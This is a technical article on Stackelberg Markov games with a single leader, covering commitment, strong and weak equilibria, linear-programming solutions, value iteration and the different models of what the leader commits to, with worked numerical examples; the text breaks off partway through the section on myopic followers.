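# Stackelberg Markov games with a single leader

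## Commitment, best responses and Markov games

A Stackelberg game has two players, a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who observes it and then chooses a best response. In a Stackelberg Markov game, the two players interact over many rounds, and their actions affect both their current payoffs and the state they face next. Such games suit problems in which one side must commit to a policy in advance and the other can study it, as when police plan airport patrols and an attacker watches them for weeks before acting.

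Stackelberg games are named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a market with two firms selling the same good. In the model, as Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) summarise it in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, one firm irrevocably announces its output, and the other sees the figure before choosing its own. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. Firms that choose at the same time each make 4 units, sell at a price of 4 and earn 16. If the first firm commits to 6 units instead, the second firm's best reply is 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9. Once the follower has chosen 3, the leader would earn more by cutting its output to 4.5, so the announcement has to bind.

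### A matrix game in which commitment pays

In the standard small example, the leader chooses the row, U or D, and the follower chooses the column, L or R. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players move simultaneously, the leader has no reason to play D, since U gives it a payoff one higher than D does in either column. A follower who works this out plays L, and both players get 1. The pair (U, L) is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only its own.

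If the leader instead commits to D before the follower moves, the follower gets 0 from L and 1 from R, so it plays R and the leader gets 2. This doubles the leader's payoff, even though D is worse for the leader in every column. The commitment works only because the leader cannot reverse it. If it could, it would switch to U once the follower had chosen R and get 3, and a follower who expected this would go back to L.

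The leader can do better still by committing to a random choice, playing U with probability $p$ and D otherwise. The follower then expects $p$ from L and $1-p$ from R, so R is a best reply as long as $p \le 1/2$. If the follower plays R, the leader expects $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$, which grows with $p$. The leader expects 2.49 at $p = 0.49$, and 2.5 at $p = 1/2$ if the follower, now indifferent, still plays R. *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) starts from this same calculation.

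The follower here must know the mixture but not the outcome of the coin toss. A follower who saw the leader's actual action would answer U with L and D with R, and the even mixture would bring the leader only 1.5 on average. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, point out more generally that randomising does not help a leader whose followers see the outcome of the draw. Mixtures are useful when followers know only the probabilities, as when an attacker who has watched patrols for a month knows their frequencies but not tomorrow's roster.

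Committing to a single action can hurt the leader. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a leader who announces rock loses. Committing to the best mixed strategy never hurts, at least when the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, and Vincent Conitzer gives a short argument for this in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017). Take any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game and let the leader commit to its strategy from that equilibrium. Every action the follower uses in the equilibrium is still a best reply, and the follower picks the best reply the leader likes most, so the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff. In zero-sum games, committing to the best mixed strategy gains the leader nothing, by von Neumann's minimax theorem.

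Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved the stronger result that later work relies on. They drop the assumption about ties, so the leader may have a range of possible payoffs. They show that the lowest and highest payoffs in this range are at least as high as the leader's lowest and highest Nash payoffs, respectively. The same holds for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately recommends one to each player, and neither gains by disobeying.

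The leader's relative gain from commitment has no upper bound. Letchford and colleagues use a variant of the example in which the payoffs are $(\varepsilon, 1)$ at UL, $(1, 0)$ at UR, $(0, 0)$ at DL and $(1-\varepsilon, 1)$ at DR, for small $\varepsilon$. Simultaneous play again ends at UL and gives the leader $\varepsilon$. Committing to D gives it $1-\varepsilon$, which is 99 times as much when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

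All of this assumes that the leader knows the follower's payoffs, and a follower has reason to lie about them. Suppose the follower in the running example reports a payoff of 0 for DR instead of 1. Given this report, R is a best reply only when the leader plays D for certain, and then only as a tie. The leader's best commitment is now D, for a payoff of 2, and the follower's true payoff is 1 instead of the 0.5 it would have got by reporting honestly. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) recounts an earlier theorem on the limit of such manipulation. By a suitable lie, the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least what it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. In the example that amount is 1, which is no more than the leader got without commitment.

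### Ties and pure replies

The figure of 2.5 depends on a favour. At $p = 1/2$ the follower expects 0.5 from either column, and if it happened to choose L the leader would get 0.5 as well. Writers on these games therefore distinguish two solutions. In a **strong Stackelberg equilibrium** the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and the leader chooses the best commitment on that understanding. In a **weak Stackelberg equilibrium** the follower breaks ties against the leader. If $BR(x)$ is the set of the follower's best responses to a commitment $x$, and $u_L$ is the leader's expected payoff, the two versions lead to two values:

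$$V^{+} = \max_{x}\ \max_{y \in BR(x)} u_L(x,y), \qquad V^{-} = \sup_{x}\ \min_{y \in BR(x)} u_L(x,y).$$

The second expression uses a supremum, or least upper bound, because a best commitment may not exist. In the running game, when the follower breaks ties against the leader, the leader gets $2+p$ for every $p$ below one half but only 0.5 at one half. The leader's payoff can get arbitrarily close to 2.5 but cannot reach it, so the game has no weak equilibrium. A strong equilibrium always exists. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) extends both results to players who care about risk.

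In this game the two values agree, $V^{+} = V^{-} = 2.5$, and the leader can do without the optimistic assumption by making an arbitrarily small concession. This is the usual defence of the strong version. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, credit von Stengel and Zamir with the theorem behind it, which states that the two values coincide for almost all payoff matrices. The exceptions are games in which the leader cannot break the tie by slightly changing its mixture. For instance, if all four of the follower's payoffs are zero, the leader gets 3 from a friendly follower and only 1 from a hostile one, and no small change to its mixture removes the follower's indifference.

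Even when the values agree, the leader's choice is fragile. Bulinski and colleagues also prove that if the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the optimal commitment is unique, and it is either a single action or a mixture at which some other best reply of the follower would leave the leader worse off. In the example, this happens because the leader's payoff is linear in its mixture as long as the follower's reply stays the same, so the leader keeps shifting weight towards its better action until it reaches either a pure action or the point where the follower is about to switch. Stopping just short of that point helps only a little against a careless follower. At $p = 0.49$, a follower who mistakenly plays L loses 0.02 and lowers the leader's payoff by 2.

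The follower never needs to randomise. Its expected payoff from a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs from the single actions, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If several actions tie for best, the leader's payoff from a mixture of them is also an average, so some single action is at least as good for the leader as any mixture. This argument assumes that the follower cares only about its expected payoff. Sinha studies risk-averse followers whose payoffs also depend on something neither player controls, such as the weather. If one action gives 1 in rain and 0 in sunshine and another does the reverse, an even mixture gives an expected payoff of one half in either weather, and a risk-averse follower can strictly prefer it to both actions.

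### One linear program for each follower action

Trying out every mixture works for two rows and fails for many. Restrict a leader with ten actions to probabilities in whole percentages, and it still has about four trillion mixtures to check, without any guarantee that the exact optimum is among them. Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method in 2006 that avoids the search. Because a single action is enough for the follower's reply, the leader can take the follower's actions one at a time and find, for each, the best mixture to which that action is a best reply. For a follower action $b$ the problem is

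$$\max_{x}\ \sum_{a} x_a\, u_L(a,b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x_a\, u_F(a,b) \ \ge\ \sum_a x_a\, u_F(a,b') \ \text{ for every } b',$$

with $x_a \ge 0$ and $\sum_a x_a = 1$. Here $x_a$ is the probability of the leader's action $a$, and the inequalities keep the follower from preferring some other action $b'$. The objective and the constraints are all linear in $x$, which makes this a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve in time polynomial in its size. Some of the programs may have no solution, when no mixture makes $b$ a best reply, but at least one must. The leader takes the program with the highest value and commits to its $x$.

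In the running game, the program for L maximises $x_U$ subject to $x_U \ge x_D$, which gives $x_U = 1$ and value 1. The program for R maximises $3x_U + 2x_D$ subject to $x_D \ge x_U$, which gives the even mixture and value 2.5. The second value is higher, so the leader commits to the even mixture. Using weak inequalities amounts to assuming that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is harder, as far as anyone knows. Conitzer reviews the evidence in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. The problem of finding any one equilibrium of a two-player matrix game is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems whose solutions are sure to exist but for which nobody has a polynomial-time method. The best-known algorithm, due to Lemke and Howson, takes exponential time on some families of games. Asking for the Nash equilibrium that is best for the leader is worse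 again, being NP-hard even to approximate. What makes commitment easier is that only the follower's incentives enter as constraints. A Nash equilibrium has to satisfy both players' incentives together, and the direct way to do that is to guess which actions each player uses, out of exponentially many combinations. (The ordering does not carry over to games with many states, where the best commitment is itself NP-hard in general.)

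Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, later merged the separate programs into one. Its variables are the probabilities $p(a,b)$ of every pair of actions, and its constraints ensure that a follower told to play $b$ has no reason to play anything else. They prove that some optimal solution puts all its weight on a single $b$, so it also solves one of the original programs. The merged program is the linear program for the correlated equilibrium that is best for the leader, with the leader's own incentive constraints left out. Since dropping constraints cannot lower a maximum, this gives a quick proof of part of von Stengel and Zamir's theorem. On randomly generated games with 50 actions a side, the merged program was usually faster than the separate programs, except on random games of pure conflict. Preliminary runs suggested that it scales less well beyond that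 size.

### Markov decision processes

Games played over time build on the **Markov decision process**, a model with a single decision-maker. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that the next state will be $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A **policy** is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if the choice depends only on the current state.

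To compare streams of rewards, the model applies a **discount factor** $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and counts a reward $t$ rounds ahead at $\gamma^t$ of its face value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 in every round is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ in total. The **value function** $V^{\pi}(s)$ of a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state $s$ onwards. The largest value that any policy can achieve, $V^*$, satisfies an equation named after Richard Bellman:

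$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a), \qquad Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s').$$

The **Q-function** $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterward. An agent that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally without further planning by taking an action with the highest $Q^*$ in the current state. This policy is stationary, requires no randomness, and is optimal from every starting state.

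**Value iteration** computes $V^*$ by repetition. Start from any guess $V_0$, put it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and take the result as the next guess:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big].$$

Each sweep multiplies the largest error over all states by at most $\gamma$, so after $k$ sweeps the error is at most $\gamma^k$ times its initial value. This holds because taking a maximum never magnifies the largest difference between two guesses.

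### Markov games and the follower's problem

In a **Markov game**, also called a stochastic game, two players control the same process. In each state $s$ the leader picks an action $a$ and the follower an action $b$, the players receive rewards $r_L(s,a,b)$ and $r_F(s,a,b)$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$. The game reduces to a matrix game if there is only one state and future rewards have no weight. If one player has only one action, it is a Markov decision process for the other.

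Suppose the leader commits to a stationary policy $\pi$, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The follower can average the leader's choices out of the picture:

$$r^{\pi}(s,b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r_F(s,a,b), \qquad P^{\pi}(s' \mid s,b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

Both quantities depend only on the state and the follower's own action. They define an ordinary Markov decision process, and the follower's best response is its optimal policy. Everything in the one-player theory applies, and so the follower has a best response that is stationary and does not randomise. (A leader whose policy also looked at past play would break this reduction, unless the follower treated the relevant history as part of the state.)

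A small extension of the running game illustrates the reduction. The matrix game is now the *open* state. If the follower plays L, the next round is also open. If it plays R, the next round is *shut*, so both players get zero reward whatever they do, and the game then reopens. With $\gamma = 1/2$ and the leader committing to the even mixture whenever the game is open, the follower's averaged reward in the open state is 0.5 for either action. Value iteration from zero proceeds as follows.

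| Sweep | Value of open | Value of shut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| limit | 1 | 0.5 |

The error halves with each sweep, which matches the bound. In the limit, the follower's Q-function in the open state is $0.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 1$ for L and $0.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.5 = 0.75$ for R. L and R tied in the matrix game, but playing R now makes the follower miss a round. The follower therefore always plays L, and the leader's discounted total is only 1.

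To get the follower to play R again, the leader has to play U less often. A follower who always plays R earns $1-p$ in every second round, for a total of $(1-p)/(1-\gamma^2)$, while one who always plays L earns a total of $p/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 1/2$, R is at least as good as L for the follower when $p \le 0.4$. At $p = 0.4$ both totals are 0.8, so the follower is indifferent. If it plays R, the leader gets 2.4 in every second round, for a total of 3.2. No stationary commitment gives the leader more in this game, since the leader's total is at most 2 when the follower plays L.

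The one-player theory also handles ties when there are many states. The follower's Q-function determines which actions are optimal in each state, and any policy that uses only these actions is a best response. A second Markov decision process allows only these actions and replaces the follower's rewards with the leader's. Maximising in it gives the reply assumed in the strong version, and minimising gives the reply assumed in the weak one. In the example at $p = 0.4$, these replies are worth 3.2 and 0.8 to the leader. Han Zhong and colleagues define the weak version's reply for Markov games in *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (2021). They regard finding an optimal leader policy as harder in this version because the leader must maximise over its policies while the follower minimises the leader's return over its own best responses.

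Evaluating any one stationary commitment therefore takes little computation, but Letchford and colleagues proved that finding the best one is NP-hard. In a Markov decision process, the planner can improve a policy one state at a time because nothing else reacts. A leader can't always do this, because changing its policy in one state may change what the follower does in another.

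## What the leader commits to and what the follower sees

In every example so far, the leader has fixed one policy before play and the follower has seen all of it, but not all papers on Stackelberg Markov games use this setup. In *Large Legislative Models* (2024), the policymaker in a "Stackelberg-Markov game" makes a single commitment for a whole episode, and everyone else then plays under it. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a "Markov Stackelberg game" has a new one-round game in every state, in which the leader chooses an action and the followers respond to it. Two papers can therefore report Stackelberg solutions of the same Markov game with different payoffs for the leader.

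The name "Stackelberg Markov game" covers three models. Under **whole-policy commitment**, the leader fixes its policy for all states before play starts. Under **state-by-state commitment**, the leader commits to a mixture over actions for each state only when play reaches it, and the follower sees that mixture. With **announced actions**, the leader names a single action in the current state, and the follower sees it before replying.

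The running matrix game has one state and one round, so committing to the whole policy and committing state by state are equivalent. Either way, the leader gets 2.5 from the even mixture. When the leader announces its action instead, randomising does not help, and its best payoff is 2, from announcing D.

### Whole-policy commitment

The leader publishes a policy $\pi$ for every state. The follower works out a best response $\phi$. Play then starts in some state $s_0$, and neither player revises anything. Write $V_L^{\pi,\phi}(s_0)$ for the leader's expected discounted total. In the strong version, the leader solves

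$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{\phi \in BR(\pi)} V_L^{\pi,\phi}(s_0).$$

The leader's maximisation problem contains the follower's, which defines the set $BR(\pi)$. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, identifies this as bilevel optimisation and adds that a leader whose policy the follower cannot observe is not really a leader.

A commitment that is best from one starting state may not be best from another. In *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games*, Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019) define a **stationary strong Stackelberg equilibrium** as a pair of stationary policies $(\pi^*, \phi^*)$ such that $\phi^*$ is the follower's best response to $\pi^*$, with ties broken in the leader's favour, and no other stationary commitment gives the leader more from *any* state. They prove that a best stationary commitment exists for each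 starting state, but they also found a game in which no single commitment is best from every state. In the game with an open and a shut state, playing U with probability 0.4 is best from either state, since starting in the shut state only delays everything by a round.

In *Solving strong Stackelberg equilibrium in stochastic games*, Bucarey, Ordoñez and colleagues restrict the leader to stationary policies with police patrols in mind. They argue that the choice of where to patrol next should not depend on past patrols, and that a policy that never changes is easy to explain to officers. But they credit Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Satinder Singh with showing that the best stationary commitment can fall arbitrarily far short of the best commitment overall.

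A leader can also commit to sending signals. It draws its action together with a message, and the follower reads the message before choosing. In a matrix game this gains the leader nothing, because it could instead commit to the mixture that goes with the message giving it the highest expected payoff. Letchford and colleagues show that signals can help the leader once there are several states. Their example has two rounds and no discounting. In the first round only the follower has a choice. It can stop, which gives it 1 and the leader 0, or continue for no immediate reward. In the second round the leader chooses U or D and the follower chooses L or R. The payoffs, leader's first, are (2, 0.1) at UL, (0, 2) at DR and zero elsewhere, where 0.1 stands for any small number.

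Without signals, the leader gets nothing. It gains only if the follower continues and then plays L, and the follower plays L only if the leader plays U with probability at least 20/21. But then the follower expects at most 0.1 from continuing, so it stops. With signals, the leader can play U and recommend L 40% of the time, and play D and recommend R the other 60%. The follower does best to follow either recommendation. It expects $0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 2 = 1.24$ from continuing, more than the 1 it gets from stopping, so it continues and the leader gets 0.8.

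### Commitments that the leader would like to revise

A leader that commits to a whole policy must be bound by it for as long as the game lasts. Control theorists encountered this problem in the early 1970s. In *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*, Simaan and Cruz (1973) studied games in which one player dominates because it is larger or stronger, computes faster, or knows payoffs that the other does not. They let both players' decisions depend on the state as well as on time, and noted that such strategies are hard to determine.

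Cruz (1975), in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop strategies. In an open-loop strategy, the leader announces a schedule that depends only on time, such as "U in round one, D in round two". In a closed-loop strategy, it announces a rule that also depends on the state. In both cases the leader commits to everything in advance, and Cruz explains that the principle of optimality then generally fails for the leader. Under this principle, on which value iteration rests, the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever point play has reached. The principle holds for the follower as long as the leader sticks to its policy. It generally fails for the leader because some of its promises about late play were meant to influence the follower's early choices, and once the follower has made those choices, the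 leader may prefer to do something else.

Simaan and Cruz proposed the feedback Stackelberg strategy, which gives the leader the advantage of moving first one stage at a time. Both players take play from the next stage onwards as given, and the leader optimises only against the follower's reply at the current stage. Working back from the last stage gives a plan that the leader has no wish to revise. Cruz later proposed the name "Stackelberg equilibrium strategy", because engineers used "feedback" and "closed-loop" interchangeably, but this name is also ambiguous because many later papers use "Stackelberg equilibrium" for commitment to a whole policy.

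The decisions in these models are definite quantities, such as a rate of investment, so seeing the leader's commitment is the same as seeing its action. The two differ when the leader can randomise.

### State-by-state commitment

Bucarey and colleagues set out the timeline for a leader who randomises. The players observe the state, the leader commits to a mixture for it, the follower sees the mixture and replies, both collect their rewards, and the next state arrives. (Their stationary strong Stackelberg equilibrium nevertheless compares entire policies with one another, which makes it a solution to the whole-policy problem.)

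To solve one round of this, suppose the values of all later states are known to be $v_L$ and $v_F$. The current state $s$ then becomes a matrix game with payoffs

$$Q_i(s,a,b) = r_i(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, v_i(s'), \qquad i = L, F.$$

The leader solves the game in state $s$ like any matrix game, with one linear program for each follower action, and the solution gives both players new values for $s$. Doing this in every state turns one pair of value functions into another. Bucarey and colleagues call this mapping the dynamic programming operator $T$.

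The operator approach comes from Eric Denardo, and Ward Whitt developed it further for games. Denardo described a sequential problem entirely by what one step does to a guess about future values. If both players' policies are fixed, each step shrinks the error, just as a sweep of value iteration does. Repeating the step therefore converges to the policies' true values, the only pair of value functions that the step leaves unchanged. But the operator $T$ chooses the policies again at every step, so the shrinking argument can fail.

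A **fixed point equilibrium** is a pair of policies $(\pi,\phi)$ that this procedure maps to itself. If we build each state's matrix game using the pair's own values as $v_L$ and $v_F$, then in every state $\pi$ is the leader's best mixture to commit to and $\phi$ is the follower's best reply, with ties broken in the leader's favour.

The open-and-shut game shows how to check one. With $\gamma = 1/2$, suppose the leader plays U with probability 0.4 when the game is open and the follower plays R. The open state is worth 3.2 to the leader and 0.8 to the follower, and the shut state is worth half as much to each. After L the next round is open, and after R it is shut, so the matrix game for the open state is

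| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2.6, 1.4 | 3.8, 0.2 |
| **D** | 1.6, 0.4 | 2.8, 1.2 |

If the leader plays U with probability $p$, the follower expects $0.4 + p$ from L and $1.2 - p$ from R, so it is willing to play R as long as $p \le 0.4$. At $p = 0.4$, with the follower playing R, the leader gets $0.4 \times 3.8 + 0.6 \times 2.8 = 3.2$. The leader's best alternative is to play U for certain, which leads the follower to play L and gives the leader 2.6. Solving this game therefore gives back the same policies, and the leader gets the same 3.2 as under the best stationary commitment. In other games, this solution and the best stationary commitment can differ.

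### Announced actions

Könönen (2004), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in Markov games*, uses the model with announced actions. The leader's policy assigns an action to each state. The follower's policy assigns an action to each combination of a state and a leader's action, so it also covers announcements that the leader never makes. With $Q_L$ and $Q_F$ as above, the solution satisfies

$$\phi(s,a) \in \arg\max_b Q_F(s,a,b), \qquad \pi(s) \in \arg\max_a Q_L\big(s,a,\phi(s,a)\big)$$

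in every state, where the values inside $Q_L$ and $Q_F$ are those that $\pi$ and $\phi$ produce. If two replies tie, the players need a rule for choosing between them, such as the friendly follower of the strong version. Könönen also points out that nobody has to announce anything aloud. If both players know both sets of payoffs and the leader's best action is unique, each can compute the announcement and the reply alone.

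In the open-and-shut game, the leader announces D whenever the game is open, and the follower plays R. The leader gets 2 in every second round, for a discounted total of $2/(1-\tfrac14) \approx 2.67$. If it announced U once, the follower would play L and the leader would get $1 + \tfrac12 \times 2.67 \approx 2.33$, so it has no reason to deviate. The 2.67 is still less than the 3.2 it could get by committing to a mixture.

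Başar, Haurie and Ricci (1985), in *On the Dominance of Capitalists Leadership in a 'Feedback-Stackelberg' Solution*, argue that committing one period at a time often suits economics better than announcing a full plan, because a firm or a government may have to move first without being able to say what it will do in ten years. In their model, workers choose what share of output to consume, and capitalists choose how much of the remainder to invest. Claiming a larger share reduces output, for example through strikes. If the workers lead, the outcome is the same as without a leader. In the two-period version, this is because the capitalists' best investment does not depend on the workers' claim. If the capitalists lead by announcing their investment at the start of each period, the workers claim a smaller share and both groups end up better off.

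Başar and colleagues also recall an earlier result by Matti Pohjola on the original model, which had no bargaining cost and in which the leader announced its entire course of action. Both groups gained whichever one led, but neither wanted to be the leader. A feedback leader, which commits one stage at a time, may gain nothing from leading. Simaan and Cruz had already given an example of this, and Başar and colleagues suspect that it is one reason economists made little use of the idea.

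Breton, Alj and Haurie (1988), in *Sequential Stackelberg equilibria in two-person games*, gave the solution a general form using Denardo's operators. Their follower sees the leader's action, not just the probabilities of the leader's possible actions. They matched their sequential Stackelberg equilibrium to a sequential Nash equilibrium of a larger game. They also gave an algorithm for the zero-sum case, where the leader gets the most it can guarantee against a hostile reply.

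### Splitting a state into turns

Könönen draws a larger game of this kind for a single state in which each player has two actions. He replaces the state with three substates. In $s_1$ only the leader moves, and its choice leads with certainty to $s_2$ or $s_3$, with no reward. Only the follower moves in $s_2$ and $s_3$. In the running game, the follower in $s_2$ knows that the leader chose U and picks between payoffs of (1, 1) and (3, 0). In $s_3$ it knows that the leader chose D and picks between (0, 0) and (2, 1). The players then collect their rewards, and the game moves at random to the next state.

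With $n$ leader actions, each state becomes $n+1$ substates, and a game of $T$ rounds becomes one of $2T$ turns. Discounting each turn by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ keeps the discount for a full round at $\gamma$. It also multiplies every total payoff by $\sqrt{\gamma}$, which doesn't change any player's choices.

The result is a turn-taking game in which each player knows everything that has happened, as in chess. Such games can have several Nash equilibria, and the running example does if the follower chooses among complete plans for replying to the leader.

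| | L always | L after U, R after D | R after U, L after D | R always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

In one equilibrium the leader plays D and the follower answers U with L and D with R. In another, the leader plays U because the follower plans to play L whatever happens. That plan is an empty threat, because if the leader did play D, the follower would get 1 from R and 0 from L. Backward induction removes the threat by first settling what the follower does in $s_2$ and $s_3$, and then letting the leader choose in $s_1$ knowing the answers. The same calculation defines the solution with announced actions. If the game has a last round, the calculation can start there and work backward. Otherwise, the same conditions become equations that the values of all the states must satisfy together.

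The announced-action solution is therefore the backward-induction solution of a turn-taking game, and it need not be the best whole-policy commitment. At each turn the leader does what is best for it from then on, so it never wants to revise its plan. But it cannot use mixtures, or promises and threats that it would later rather drop. In the two running games, the leader loses only by giving up mixtures, since 2 and 2.67 are also the most it could get by committing in advance to a policy that never randomises.

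### Which model each method solves

A method may solve its own model correctly without computing the best commitment to a whole policy. The versions of value iteration and policy iteration that Bucarey and colleagues study apply the operator $T$, so they look for a fixed point equilibrium. Vorobeychik and Singh instead wrote a single optimisation problem for the best stationary commitment. Letchford and colleagues allow the leader unlimited memory and signals, and adapt QPACE, an algorithm that approximates the set of payoffs players can achieve in a Markov game. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2021) studies a leader who acts only once, after which the follower faces a Markov decision process determined by that action. Announcing the action therefore commits the leader for the whole game.

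| Method | Leader commits to | Follower sees | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value and policy iteration (Bucarey and colleagues) | a mixture in the current state | the mixture | state-by-state commitment |
| Optimisation problem of Vorobeychik and Singh | a stationary policy | the policy | whole-policy commitment |
| Adapted QPACE (Letchford and colleagues) | a history-dependent policy with signals | the policy, and each signal when it arrives | whole-policy commitment |
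| Stackelberg Q-learning (Könönen) | one action in the current state | the action | announced actions |
| Learning from samples (Bai and colleagues) | one action for the whole episode | the action | whole-policy commitment, without mixtures |

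## When the game reduces to one-agent planning

The operator $T$ from the previous section updates the leader's and follower's value functions together. A change in the estimate of the follower's future payoffs can change its best reply in some state, and the leader's payoff there may then change by far more than the estimate did. Applying $T$ repeatedly can therefore fail to converge. This can't happen if the follower's reply never depends on its future payoffs, and Bucarey and colleagues showed that the leader then has its own Bellman operator.

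In the running matrix game, the follower is willing to play R as long as the leader plays U at most half the time. In the open-and-shut game, this limit fell to 0.4 because playing R made the follower lose a round. A **myopic follower**'s best response depends only on its immediate reward, so its limits never move in this way.

### An operator for the leader alone

From here on the players may have different discount factors, $\gamma_L$ and $\gamma_F$. Let $B_s(x)$ be the set of follower actions that earn the most immediate reward in state $s$ when the leader plays the mixture $x$:

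$$B_s(x) = \arg\max_{b}\ \sum_a x_a\, r_F(s,a,b).$$

If the follower is myopic, these are its best replies, and the leader's operator is

$$(T_L v)(s) = \max_{x}\ \max_{b \in B_s(x)}\ \sum_a x_a \Big[ r_L(s,a,b) + \gamma_L \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, v(s') \Big].$$

The inner maximum breaks the follower's ties in the leader's favour. The follower's value function appears nowhere.

$T_L$ is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Take two guesses $v$ and $w$ that differ by at most $d$ in any state. For a fixed mixture and a fixed reply, replacing $v$ by $w$ changes the leader's expected total by at most $\gamma_L d$, because the rewards stay the same and the future enters as a weighted average times $\gamma_L$. The leader chooses from the same pairs of mixture and reply under both guesses, and a maximum over a fixed set cannot move further than its terms do.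 Writing $\|\cdot\|$ for the largest absolute value over all states, we get

$$\|T_L v - T_L w\| \ \le\ \gamma_L\, \|v - w\|.$$

By Banach's fixed point theorem, there is then exactly one function $v^*$ with $T_L v^* = v^*$, and applying $T_L$ repeatedly converges to it from any starting guess. This argument requires the set of pairs available to the leader to be fixed, so it fails in a general game, where that set changes with the follower's values.

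In a small example, state X is the running matrix game. The next state is X if the leader plays U and Y if it plays D. In Y neither player has a choice. The leader receives 8, the follower receives nothing, and play returns to X. Both discount factors are $1/2$.

The follower's action does not affect the next state. If the future is worth $c_U$ to the follower after U and $c_D$ after D, and the leader plays U with probability $p$, then L gives the follower an expected payoff of $p(1+c_U) + (1-p)c_D$ and R gives $p\,c_U + (1-p)(1+c_D)$. The future terms cancel, so R is a best reply whenever $p \le 1/2$, as in the matrix game.

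As in the matrix game, the leader's best mixture for each reply lies at a corner of the region where that reply is optimal. In state X these regions are the intervals from 0 to $1/2$ for R and from $1/2$ to 1 for L. Each interval has two endpoints, so there are four options.

| Leader's mixture in X | Follower's reply | Leader's reward now | Chance that Y comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| U for certain | L | 1 | 0 |
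| U and D evenly | L | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| U and D evenly | R | 2.5 | 1/2 |
| D for certain | R | 2 | 1 |

With these options as its actions, the leader faces an ordinary Markov decision process with two states. The same construction works for any myopic follower. With many actions, there can be too many corners to list, so in practice the leader solves one linear program for each follower action, as in a matrix game. Only the objective changes between sweeps, because the constraints come from the follower's immediate rewards.

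### Value iteration and policy iteration

Value iteration starts from $v_0 = 0$ and sets $v_n = T_L v_{n-1}$. In the example, each sweep sets the value of X to the value of the best of its four options, and the value of Y to $8 + \tfrac12 v_{n-1}(X)$.

| Sweep | Value of X | Value of Y | Leader's choice in X | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 8 | U and D evenly | 5.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 9.25 | D | 2.75 |
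| 3 | 6.625 | 11 | D | 1.375 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 11.31 | D | 0.69 |
| 5 | 7.66 | 11.75 | D | 0.34 |
| limit | 8 | 12 | D | 0 |

In the first sweep, the leader plays as if only one round were left and uses its best one-round mixture. From the second sweep on, it plays D for certain. This gives up half a point now for a sure visit to Y instead of an even chance of one, which is better whenever Y is worth over 2 points more than X. In the limit, $v(X) = 2 + \tfrac12 v(Y)$ and $v(Y) = 8 + \tfrac12 v(X)$, so $v(X) = 8$ and $v(Y) = 12$. At these values, the even mixture would be worth only $2.5 + \tfrac14 \cdot 8 + \tfrac14 \cdot 12 = 7.5$ in X, so the leader keeps playing D.

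Bucarey and colleagues bound the error after $n$ sweeps by

$$\|v^* - v_n\| \ \le\ \frac{2\,\gamma_L^{\,n}\, \|r_L\|}{1-\gamma_L},$$

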